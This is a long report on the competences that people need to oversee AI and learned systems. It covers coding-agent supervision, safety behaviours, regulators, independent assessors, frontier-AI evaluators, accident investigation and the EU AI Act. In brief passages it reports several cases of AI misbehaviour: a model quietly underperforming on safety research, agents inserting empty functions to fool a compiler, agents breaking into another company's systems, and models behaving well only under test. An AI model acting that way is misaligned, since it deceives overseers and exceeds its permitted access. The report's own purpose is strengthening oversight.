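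Developers' trust in AI-written code was falling before agents became this capable. Dubach cites Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, in which 46% of developers said they didn't trust AI output and 66% said their top frustration was answers that were "almost right but not quite". Almost-right code is hard to review because it shows few obvious signs of trouble. But the survey recorded developers' opinions, not how many defects the code contained.

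Adding more reviewing agents may not solve the problem. In an advertisement in Osmani's newsletter, the company Teleport says it spent three months and the effort of 13 engineers using AI to find security flaws in its own code. It says it built an elaborate system in which agents argued over one another's findings, but a person with one open file and a plain prompt did better. An advertisement is weak evidence, but there is good reason to expect diminishing returns, because agents that run on the same model may miss the same flaws, just as networks trained on the same data can fail on the same inputs.

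Relying on an agent's report of its own work is also risky. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. An engineer therefore has to check an agent's work by running the software or inspecting the evidence directly.

### Does the supervisor still need to know how to code?

There is a serious case that clear specifications and strong tests can replace deep knowledge of code. Danjou, an engineer who can't write Rust, used agents to move a command-line tool from Python to Rust, one command at a time, and released it. Nobody read all of GitHub's new code, and GitHub kept releasing the product. Checks are also getting stronger. In 2024, the Rust Foundation and Amazon's cloud division launched a contest to verify Rust's standard library, the shared code most Rust programs depend on. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust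 Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes how that work moved beyond handwritten proofs.

The Bun project better supports the other side. Sumner had written the original, knew which memory problems kept recurring in it, and had once translated another large program between languages by hand. That experience shaped the two guides that every agent followed. He also recognised the empty functions as a trick to satisfy the compiler, which someone who knew only that the number of errors was falling might have mistaken for progress.

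In *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, Matsakis (2026) believes that people will still have a role in programming and that the design of programming languages still matters. Matsakis has made a career of designing languages, and so has an interest in the answer. But the Bun project supports the point about language design, because Sumner chose Rust largely for the mistakes its compiler would catch automatically.

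The disagreement is partly about what counts as knowing how to code. Danjou's experience suggests that a supervisor doesn't need to be fluent in a particular language when an old program shows what the right answer is. It's much harder to supervise without knowing how software fails, because an engineer uses that knowledge to decide which tests to ask for and to recognise suspicious results. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that even perfect tests only compare the software with what somebody asked for.

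For safety-related software, this is a reason to keep people with deep knowledge. Suppose agents rewrote the ordinary code in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, and the new version passed every test written for the old one. That would be good evidence that the rewrite hadn't changed the system's tested behaviour. But it wouldn't show how the system handles pedestrians who sit or lie in the road, because the original specification left them out. An engineer needs to understand both braking and software to notice that a test is missing.

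These accounts can't show how much coding knowledge is enough. They come from people whose projects succeeded, and some of those people work for companies that sell coding agents. A team whose rewrite failed has less reason to publish an account of it. A fair test would give the same agents and the same planted defects to supervisors who know the language and to supervisors who don't, then count the defects each group let through.

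Future supervisors will also need a way to gain their knowledge. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley, who created Zig, remembers Sumner joining the Zig community about five years earlier and taking on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve. Kelley says that the engineering was mediocre but that Sumner learned a great deal, and considers tackling such problems the best way to improve. An agent would now solve many of them before a beginner had time to struggle with them.

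## Which behaviours and ways of working with others does the job require?

British training schemes list behaviours beside knowledge and skills because someone can know what to do and be able to do it, yet still not do it. For example, an engineer who knows how software fails may spot a suspicious result but keep quiet because the release is due on Friday.

The distinction between knowledge and behaviour matters after an accident, because a shortfall in each has a different remedy. *Skills needed for the safe adoption of emerging technologies in engineering* (2023), a report by the Royal Society of Arts in partnership with the safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, describes a death at a bottled-water company in 2015. A piece of plastic wrap had set off the sensor alarm of a driverless forklift. A worker did not press the emergency stop, for reasons the report doesn't give, and the forklift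 crushed the worker when it resumed automatic operation. If the worker didn't know that the forklift could restart, the remedy was teaching, but if everyone on the site knew and skipped the button to save time, another lesson on forklifts would probably have changed little.

### Behaviours that other people can see

Skills England's definition of behaviours includes mindsets. Nobody can observe a mindset directly, so an assessor needs something that a colleague could see or find in a record. The table gives an invented example for each of five behaviours.

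| Behaviour | What a colleague could observe |
|---|---|
| Stating uncertainty | The engineer writes in the test report that the 3,000 clean frames came from only 30 drives, and gives the weaker claim that follows |
| Declining work beyond one's competence | A veteran of conventional braking software refuses to approve training data alone and asks for a supervisor who has done it before |
| Questioning a good test result | A detector's score jumps overnight, and the engineer searches for test images that have leaked into training before reporting the gain |
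| Stopping a system at a cost to the schedule | The engineer halts road tests after a miss that nobody can explain, and records what must happen before they restart |
| Reporting near misses | A safety driver brakes in time for a pedestrian the car had missed, and reports it although no one came to harm |

Counting stops and overrides would be a poor way to assess an engineer. An engineer who halts every test has the same problem as an overseer who overrides every decision. One participant in the RSA's consultations complained that "safety people can kill anything". It is fairer to judge a stop by what the engineer knew at the time, since a stop that uncovers no fault may still have been right.

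Some of the occasions that call for these behaviours are also rare, so an assessor may have to stage them. The RSA describes exercises from the IChemE Safety Centre, which specialises in the safety of industrial processes. Participants work through an accident based on real events and make decisions at key moments without knowing how it ends.

### What experts say the job needs

The RSA's framework divides the skills engineers need into four categories:

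- Technical skills include data analysis and, especially for team leaders, working across disciplines.
- Digital skills include programming, design software and machine learning.
- Safety skills include assessing risk, testing in real conditions and knowing how to intervene safely when people and machines work together.
- Transferable skills include systems thinking, such as working out how a change in one part of a system will affect the rest.

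Behaviours come up mainly in the recommendations and have no category of their own. There, the RSA warns that even when everyone has the right skills, accidents can happen if workers don't feel able to challenge senior colleagues.

The RSA used a range of methods, but none in depth. For its literature review, it searched Google and looked at the first 40 results, along with the websites of selected organisations. It scanned news and social media for developments in robotics, connected devices and hydrogen. It also held workshops, whose attendance table adds up to 32 people, including 12 consultants and 5 engineers. It analysed a European classification of jobs using scores from algorithms that match descriptions of skills to descriptions of occupations. Programming ranked first among the digital skills because the RSA gave more weight to occupations that employ more people. Such scores can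 identify which skills are common in today's jobs, but not which ones prevent accidents.

The report also lists "Adeno-associated viruses" as a robot programming language, apparently after garbling the name of the robot maker ABB. The error doesn't discredit the four categories, but someone who programs robots would have caught it.

For *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)*, Naiseh, Bentley and Ramchurn (2022) consulted experts at a three-hour workshop in September 2021. Forty attended the first half, and 14 stayed to help design a curriculum. They produced a draft list of 20 skills, including communication, critical thinking, risk assessment, programming and hardware design. They accepted the technical skills as necessary for every role, though the paper adds that the level needed will vary.

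Osborne and Nicholson later wrote that many of these experts found it difficult to imagine the core topics and skills before more research was done. Naiseh and colleagues report this difficulty but do not say how many experts shared it, and they raise it while discussing how hard it is to staff and deliver courses that span several disciplines. The experts could evidently name skills but were less sure which topics should form the core of a course.

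Consultations like these can show what practitioners worry about and produce a list of skills worth testing. When people from different fields independently raise the same problem, it probably deserves attention. But consultations can't show that people with the listed skills build safer systems, or that the list is complete. Participants who stay until the end may also differ from those who leave. A stronger study would train half of a group of engineers in one of the listed skills, give the whole group a test report with a hidden flaw, and count how many in each half question the report.

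*The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) analysed job advertisements for machine-learning engineers and found that employers asserted a need for interpersonal skills far more often than they specified what those skills were. An applicant who reads "good communicator", for example, can't tell whether the job involves explaining error rates to a doctor or telling a manager that the release has to wait. Of the advertisements that asked for collaboration, 60.3% mentioned working across functions, such as with product managers or domain experts, while 28.2% mentioned teamwork.

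### A requirement that nobody owns

Interviews about actual projects show why working across functions is hard. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 practitioners at 28 organisations. Thirteen of the organisations built the model first and designed a product around it later, while another 13 started with the product. Either way, the people building the model were often given limited requirements, which rarely covered anything beyond accuracy and data security.

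Some of the trouble came from people using the same word differently. Data scientists may use "performance" to mean accuracy, while many software engineers use it to mean response time. Some people also didn't understand what the other side's work involves. One project manager wanted to promise a product with no false positives, and one model team received a spreadsheet of 50 rows as training data. People hired to collect data didn't always know what the project was for.

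Responsibility for testing was often unclear. Several members of model teams said their responsibility ended once they had delivered a model and evaluated its accuracy. In several organisations, the product team had no plan for testing the whole system either. Some companies gave the job to a quality-assurance department that had never tested a product that used machine learning. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data on how their systems behaved in use.

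Suppose a car company asks a model team for a stop-sign detector with a certain accuracy. The team meets the target on a powerful office computer. The product team installs the detector in the car, confirms that it runs, and assumes the model team has checked its speed. On the car's smaller computer, each answer arrives half a second late. At 45 mph the car travels about 10 metres in that time, an eighth of the 80 metres it has to find the sign and stop. Both teams have met their written requirements, but neither set of requirements includes a limit on how soon the car must begin to brake after the sign comes into view.

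This example is invented, but participants told Nahar and colleagues that neglecting response time and similar qualities had caused problems when they integrated and ran their systems. The interviews can't show how common such failures are, since many organisations were represented by only one person. The breakdown of participants also doesn't list safety engineers separately, and only two of the 45 participants were domain experts.

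More recent studies find similar gaps. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026), a study of a public-sector project, the technical team proposed using AI before anyone had defined what it was for. The team then wrote the requirements for a use that others had only endorsed. The team also depended on decisions and resources from other teams over which it had little authority. The categories for sorting proposals also had to be defined before anyone could label the data for the model.

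When a team buys or borrows a model, it can also be unclear who is responsible for problems with it. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) reports confusion over who should fix accessibility problems and pay for the work when one team puts another team's generative model into its product.

One remedy is to give every requirement an owner. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends documents for the whole system, its subsystems and each component, written in terms that every role understands and approved by the relevant owners. In the stop-sign example, someone would be responsible for the time from first sight of the sign to braking, and would divide it between the camera, the detector and the brakes. Someone must still notice that this time matters, so asking "who tests this in the car?" at the first meeting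 may save more trouble than improving the detector's score.

### What assurance misses when it covers only the machine

An analysis can leave out the people around the machine even when someone is responsible for every technical requirement. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 demonstrator projects supported by York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme. Only one had used a method for studying the wider work system, meaning the people, tasks, tools, surroundings and organisation that the machine joins.

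That project adapted an AI system for the Welsh Ambulance Service. Its researchers observed and interviewed people to find out how the parts of the service affected one another, then based their recommendations on the whole service. They also drew up a "people map" of users and other stakeholders.

A project on fruit-picking robots listed hazards and scored their severity, but Preston and colleagues could not tell whether it had covered the full system, so they say some hazards could have been missed. In an invented example, pickers stack their crates in the robot's lane at the end of a shift. The robot correctly stops, and the pickers get used to reaching in front of it to clear the way. Engineers who analysed only the robot's sensors and software might miss this danger, which someone who had spent an afternoon in the field would see.

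The review doesn't show that any project overlooked a hazard that later hurt someone. York researchers carried it out after the projects had ended and are developing a framework for the kind of analysis they found lacking. Several projects had consulted users or applied broader methods of hazard analysis. One surveyed healthcare workers about the training they would need to operate assistive robots.

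Research from outside York has found a similar gap. Strong, Rogers and colleagues reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare and found that most judged success by short-term performance on a task, not by what happened to patients or the health system. In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) warn that wrong assumptions about how people will interact with AI often lead to breakdowns, which is another reason to revisit a safety case once the system is in use. The job requires engineers to go and watch the work, and to return after people have had time to adapt to the machine.

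### Expertise in talking to experts

No engineer can master machine learning, braking, road design and the habits of fruit pickers. An engineer might instead need what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with the people who do the work of a field. They distinguish this from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work itself. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners, who correct their mistakes, and not through reading alone.

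Collins, who had spent decades studying gravitational-wave physicists, tested this. Collins and a physicist answered the same questions about the field, and nine of its researchers tried to identify the physicist's answers. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins's.

Interactional expertise covers much of what a safety engineer or assessor needs when questioning a data scientist. Suppose the assessor asks whether frames from the same drive appear in both the training and test images, and the data scientist replies, "We shuffled everything before we split it." Someone with interactional expertise would recognise that shuffling individual frames is likely to put pictures from one drive into both sets, although the answer would sound reassuring to an outsider. The assessor doesn't need to know how to train a network to catch this. Nahar and colleagues similarly recommend "T-shaped" professionals,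 who have deep expertise in one area and broad knowledge of others. They also observed benefits where managers understood both software engineering and machine learning.

The idea fits less well when the overseer has to find the fault alone. A safety driver has to brake, and being able to talk fluently about braking is no substitute. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues had to choose a test that faulty code would fail, which is practical work. Collins's test measured whether someone sounded like an insider, so a person could pass such a test and still miss a planted defect. Colleagues might also trust that person too readily because they sound convincing.

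For each important field, a team needs at least one person who can do the work, and the others need enough shared language to challenge that person. This may become harder when AI agents write the code, because there may be nobody on the team who has done the work that the others need to ask about.

### Does behaviour belong to the person or the organisation?

Professional bodies usually assess individual engineers. David Short, a systems engineer interviewed by the Royal Academy of Engineering, says that ethics is prominent in interviews for chartered status but that engineers need more support with it in their later professional development. He also doubts that everyone who uses self-learning design tools understands how those tools reach decisions. Admitting to not understanding a tool is up to the individual, but it is easier in some workplaces than in others.

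The RSA puts more weight on the workplace, arguing that organisations should be responsible for developing safety skills. It suggests that they borrow from medicine: flatter hierarchies, no-blame reporting, outside bodies that protect whistleblowers, and training in finding root causes. The proposals are sensible, but the RSA gives no figures on how much they have reduced harm.

Large organisations can also make it easy to leave a problem to someone else. In interviews for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), some product managers said they had not acted on responsible AI because they believed other teams were handling it. One trusted that colleagues had already approved the tool. Problems can go unexamined in this way even when nobody is careless. At Uber, managers rarely checked the recordings of test drivers, which left a similar gap in oversight.

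Time is another condition that individuals don't control. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) reports that companies selling AI tools for safety analysis claim to cut certification effort by 60% to 80%. It asks, but does not measure, whether managers who see AI draft an analysis in minutes will still give engineers time to think about unusual cases. Even a conscientious engineer can't question every good result with only an afternoon to review a hundred pages.

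Each person is still responsible for what they do with the authority and time they have. To find out whether a failure lies with a person or with their working conditions, a manager can compare people who work under the same conditions. If nine out of ten safety drivers report near misses, the manager should talk to the tenth. If none do, the manager should find out how long a report takes to file and what happened to the last person who filed one.

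## What do managers, regulators, assessors and accident investigators need to know?

Most people who decide whether a learned system goes into use will never train a network. They work from other people's evidence, and they need to know enough to see when it doesn't support the decision. No standard sets that minimum, so the one in the last column of the table is inferred from what each role decides.

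| Role | Decision | Evidence to question | Least technical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or military duty holder | Whether to accept the risk of using the system | The failure rate and the tests behind it | How a rate becomes a number of failures across a fleet, and what a test can leave out |
| Regulator | Whether to allow the system, and on what conditions | The developer's safety case, and the people who wrote it | How a bad test can give a good result, and how to set an independent one |
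| Assessor | Whether the safety case stands up | Data, labels, test records and version history | Sampling, data leakage, and which results belong to which version |
| Investigator | What contributed to an accident, and what should change | Recordings, replays and the developer's explanation | What determines a model's behaviour, and why one replay can't show the cause |

### Accepting a risk that comes as a percentage

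With hand-written software, a manager can refuse to release a product until engineers have fixed every dangerous fault they know about. A learned component usually has known failures that engineers cannot remove one at a time, so a manager who releases it has to accept some of them.

The stop-sign detector passed 3,000 independent approaches without a miss, so its team can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one sign in 1,000. If a company puts it in 500 cars that each pass 20 stop signs a day, the fleet makes 10,000 approaches a day and could miss up to 10 signs a day under that claim. If one miss in 5,000 ends in a collision, that means up to 0.73 collisions a year, or about three every four years. With 50,000 cars and the same test result, it means up to 73 a year. So a manager has to accept the risk for a stated number of cars, and someone has to justify the 1 in 5,000,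 which depends on traffic and brakes and isn't measured by the detector's test.

Every car runs the same network, so misses may also cluster. An average of ten misses a day could mean none for six days and then 70 on a morning of low sun.

The manager should decide before release what would end the acceptance. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000 and the misses were independent, the fleet would have a day with more than 20 missed signs less than once a year. The manager could therefore order an investigation whenever the daily count passes 20, if the company can count misses, for example by comparing detections with a map of known signs.

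A manager needs to ask who built a test, which situations it omitted and whether anyone has changed the model since, but doesn't need to know how to build the test. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

### Duty holders

The British armed forces call the person who accepts a risk to life a duty holder. The more severe the risk, the more senior that person has to be. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues examine whether the Royal Navy's version of this arrangement can cope with AI.

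Equipment authorities argue in a safety case that a ship or weapon is safe to operate, and training authorities make sure that its crew can operate it safely. Civilian roads similarly have one test for the car and another for the driver. A machine that makes its own decisions fits neither category. It does part of the crew's job, but training authorities, who are used to training sailors, don't know how to check a data set, and the equipment authorities' usual way of certifying software doesn't work for it. Spayne and colleagues propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely".

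In a hypothetical example, fire breaks out in a warship's machinery space. The ship's AI calculates that the engineers inside can't control the fire or escape before it reaches a leaking fuel valve. It seals the compartment and releases a gas that removes the oxygen, which kills the engineers and saves the ship. A chief engineer might have made the same choice, but during the fire and knowing the people involved. A duty holder who approves the AI accepts choices like this in advance, without knowing which ones will arise.

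Under the proposal, a new system would receive only interim accreditation. Full accreditation would follow extensive use, and the authorities could withdraw it at any time. Meanwhile, the people who curate the training data would receive data from operations so that they could improve the system. These two parts conflict, because a network's record doesn't fully apply after it has been retrained. A peacetime record is also weak evidence of how a system will behave in war. A duty holder therefore has to ask which version of the system the record covers and where that version was used.

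In 20 interviews with defence and industry staff, Spayne and colleagues found that most interviewees confused automated systems with autonomous ones, although they knew the equipment in detail. Someone who thinks a machine follows a fixed table of responses won't ask what data it learned from. The researchers, who call their conclusions preliminary, also want organisations to ask whether a job needs autonomy at all. A duty holder can ask that without knowing any data science.

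### How the US aviation regulator judges engineers

Regulators usually know less about a system than its developers do. Downer argues in *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), the working version of *Trust and technology* (2010), that more money wouldn't solve this. He studied how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliner designs. His first example is one of the simpler tests, in which engineers fire birds from a cannon into a running engine.

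The test is meant to recreate the worst possible strike, so someone has to decide where the engine is most vulnerable and how fast the bird should travel. The FAA chose 200 knots. Critics object that aircraft often hit birds at higher speeds. The FAA replies that 200 knots stresses the fan blades most because of the size of the slice of bird each blade takes, but the Air Line Pilots Association doubts that this is proven. Settling such a question takes judgement from people who know these engines intimately, most of whom work for manufacturers. An airliner raises a vast number of similar questions.

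The FAA therefore deputises manufacturers' employees, usually people with 15 to 20 years' experience. These designees oversee tests and check designs for the regulator while the manufacturer pays them. In 1989 an internal review found that the FAA had delegated nearly all certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system, because its own staff didn't know the system well enough to contribute to the tests or verify the results. In 1993 government auditors estimated that designees were doing 90% to 95% of all the regulatory work.

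The FAA still chooses, trains and oversees the designees, and Downer calls this "second-order" regulation. Officials learn, partly from records and partly from gossip, which engineers are competent and honest and which care more about their careers. With enough interactional expertise, an official who couldn't design a flight computer can still work out whose doubts to take seriously.

Designees have an obvious conflict of interest, since they report to the FAA but are paid by the company they check. Defenders reply that manufacturers want safe aircraft too, because accidents drive away customers. After several DC-10 accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled their options to buy the aircraft, and its maker eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this reply credible but incomplete. A company whose future depends on a new aircraft may tolerate more risk, and an engineer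 who helped build a system is unlikely to be its most impartial judge. Downer wrote this before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, after which Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegated work.

When regulators judge insiders, they can also leave out people whom the insiders don't regard as experts. Downer gives the example of campaigners who want smoke hoods and backward-facing seats so that more people survive crashes. They struggle to make their case to the FAA because it defines a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash.

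### Does this work for learned systems?

Learned systems strengthen Downer's argument in one respect. Nobody can read a network's weights the way an inspector can study an engineering drawing, and the developer's team makes many of the important judgements internally, such as which rainy images to collect.

However, trusting the builders is less useful when they know less. A veteran turbine engineer knows from experience how blades fail. The people who trained a network can describe its data and settings, but often can't predict what it will do with an unusual image. A long record of similar designs also helps, but a network has no such record if its developer replaces it every few months. In another paper, Downer argues that aviation's methods of managing reliability are highly specific to aviation, and that accurate predictions for airliners shouldn't reassure anyone about nuclear plants.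 The same caution seems right for learned systems.

The argument from shared interests is also weaker outside transport. An airliner crash is public and very expensive, but if a learned component wrongly turns down loan applicants, they may never find out about the error, and the lender may lose very little.

A regulator could keep its own secret set of images and use it to check a developer's claims about a network. The FAA lacks this option with engines because they are expensive and it can't destroy an unlimited number of them, whereas running a network on another 10,000 images costs little. The regulator would still need judgement about people, because someone has to decide which images represent the worst realistic conditions, and the developer's engineers probably know best where their network is weak. Secret tests and second-order regulation therefore work better together than alone.

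### Who works for the regulator?

Both approaches need capable staff, and the most detailed publicly available figures are more than 20 years old. Downer cites a 2004 review in which government auditors examined the training records of 90 FAA certification engineers. The auditors found that 43% had received little or no technical training that directly supported certification, and that many had instead taken management courses such as "total quality management". In the 1990s, the FAA identified 23 areas in which it needed in-house specialists, but authorised 11 posts and filled eight. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees in the FAA's two main branches rose by 330%, while its certification staff grew by 31%.

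These figures describe one agency before machine learning became common. They show how a regulator can fall behind, but they are not evidence of how many people at today's agencies could question a learned component.

Some agencies are also taking on unfamiliar work. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, makes the state's emergency-management agency responsible for reviewing reports of serious incidents involving the most advanced AI models. The agency can charge large developers for the cost of administering the act, which could pay for specialists. The act requires auditors to be competent but sets no such requirement for the officials who will read their reports.

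### The independent safety assessor

An independent safety assessor judges whether a system's safety requirements are adequate and whether the system meets them, and must be separate from everyone who designs, develops or operates it. The ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013), published through the IET, divides the assessor's competence into three types:

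- Technical competence covers methods of safety analysis, the principles of safety management, and auditing skills such as checking what people say in interviews against measurements and records.
- Behavioural competence includes resisting inappropriate influence and recognising when independence is being compromised.
- Knowledge covers the technology and its setting, the relevant laws and standards, and other disciplines such as software and human factors.

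Assessors need to understand what they assess, but they don't necessarily need to be able to do all of it themselves. When a team does the assessment, the team as a whole has to be competent. Training alone isn't enough evidence of competence, and whoever hires the assessor should check competence more rigorously when a design is new or untried. According to the framework, buyers don't usually specify behavioural competencies. This is a weakness, because even an assessor who fully understands the technology is of little use if the client can talk them out of their conclusions.

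The framework's examples of technology include embedded real-time systems but not machine learning. Most of the skills still apply, though an assessor has to use them on new material. If a developer says that fewer than 5% of the labels in a large image set are wrong, the assessor can draw 60 images at random and check their labels. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the chance of finding no bad label would be 0.95^60, about 4.6%, so finding none supports the claim. The assessor has to draw the sample personally, because a developer might choose 60 tidy images without meaning to mislead.

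An assessor of a learned component also needs to see how the team separated the training images from the test images, how many models it tried before choosing one, and whether the test results came from the version it plans to release. A polished safety case can leave out all of this, and someone who has assessed only conventional software may not know to ask for it.

### Outside evaluators of advanced AI

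Demand for such people has jumped since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place. An auditor hired on time may therefore start before there is an agreed standard to audit against.

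From 2028, an Illinois act will require developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit covers compliance with the act's safety requirements, including whether the developer follows its own published safety framework, so a developer could pass by following a weak framework.

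In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. A mixed team could partly solve this problem if the auditors understand enough to challenge the researchers.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators need to be independent and to understand how tests can go wrong, for example when a model behaves well only because it is being trained or tested. Some evaluators already work inside the companies they evaluate. In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials of developers' productivity. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety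 push* reports that they have company hardware and office space but can't see customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, drew on a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report. The reviewers tried to mark every conclusion that relied on evidence the public couldn't see.

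OpenAI followed in November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. At OpenAI, Apollo will test four such claims, including one that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

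Like the FAA's designees, these evaluators are meant to combine inside knowledge with independence, but the FAA uses insiders while the AI companies let outsiders in. Downer's account suggests that the FAA's system depends heavily on informal conversation, and critics find OpenAI's terms too narrow in this respect. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

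Even full access wouldn't make the tests conclusive. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the test's specific settings. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable.

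### After an accident

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash to within a fraction of a second because the car had recorded what its software detected and did. Investigating a learned component also requires records from before the accident, because the component's behaviour comes from its training. McDermid and Parsons advise saving the software version, settings and data, and the list below adds to their advice.

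| What to preserve | What it helps an investigator find out |
|---|---|
| The exact weights, software libraries and settings | Whether the same model fails again on the same input |
| Raw sensor data as well as the system's interpretation | Whether the hazard was visible, and whether another version would have detected it |
| Timed messages between the system's functions | Whether the trouble began in sensing, understanding, deciding or acting |
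| Alerts, control inputs and any video of the overseer | What the person could have known, and how long they had |
| Training data, labels and training logs | Whether similar cases were missing or mislabelled |
| Test results and the signed acceptance of risk | What people knew when they released this version |
| The update history of the whole fleet | Which other machines might fail in the same way |

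The Illinois act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, but the report only has to give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies as serious and a short description. The act's record-keeping rules cover documents such as audit reports, not weights or logs.

Suppose a car runs a stop sign in heavy rain, and the preserved network misses the sign again when investigators replay the images. This shows which function failed, but not why. The developer suspects a shortage of rainy images, adds some and retrains the network, which now detects the sign. This doesn't prove that the shortage caused the miss, because training is partly random and retraining on the original data might also have produced a network that detects the sign. A better test would be to train ten networks with the extra images and ten without, then compare how many in each group miss the sign. Even then,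 the investigators would learn only how much the shortage raised the chance of a miss.

The miss may also fall within the rate the manager had agreed to accept. In a fleet that makes 10,000 approaches a day, a few misses are consistent with the claimed rate, but 70 in one morning suggest that the claim doesn't hold in that morning's conditions. If the miss was within the accepted rate, the investigator should ask why one missed sign was enough to cause a crash, and whether the manager understood how many misses to expect.

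Accidents like the Tempe crash seldom have a single cause. That crash involved failings in the software, the operator's attention, the car's safeguards and Uber's supervision. An investigator who stopped at the software would have left the other failings uncorrected, and they could have contributed to another crash.

An accident may even happen without anyone making a mistake that a careful person would have caught. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses the 1988 failure of an Aloha Airlines fuselage to argue that some accidents are unavoidable, because engineers have to rely on beliefs that seem reasonable at the time but turn out to be false. For a learned component, one such belief might be that German road images are close enough to British ones. A company could easily use this argument as an excuse, so an investigator should find out whether anyone tested the belief and whether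 anyone who doubted it was ignored.

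## What does the law require of people who oversee AI?

After an accident, investigators ask whether the overseer was competent, and in the European Union that is becoming a legal question. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places most of its duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, which use them in their work. A hospital that buys software for reading mammograms is a deployer.

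The Act's main rules on oversight cover "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that scores exams, sorts CVs, decides who can get a loan or assists in robotic surgery. Three articles concern people: Article 4 deals with AI literacy among staff, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who can do it. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, weakened Article 4 and delayed Articles 14 and 26.

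### Literacy for staff

Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and is not limited to high-risk systems. At first, providers and deployers had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission had wanted to move the duty from companies to itself and national governments. Lawmakers kept the duty on companies but softened it, saying that a strict duty didn't suit every kind of company and burdened small ones.

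The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks (reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). The definition does not include behaviours, the third part of the British scheme.

### Design for oversight

Article 14 is mainly a duty on designers. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online copy of the amended text, lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

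- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Laws rarely name a psychological bias. But being aware of a bias does little to protect against it, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when a model's advice was wrong.

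Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for systems that identify someone from a distance, for example by their face. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds little if the same lookalikes fool both people. EU or national law can drop the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, although a false match could do serious harm in those areas.

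### Competence for overseers

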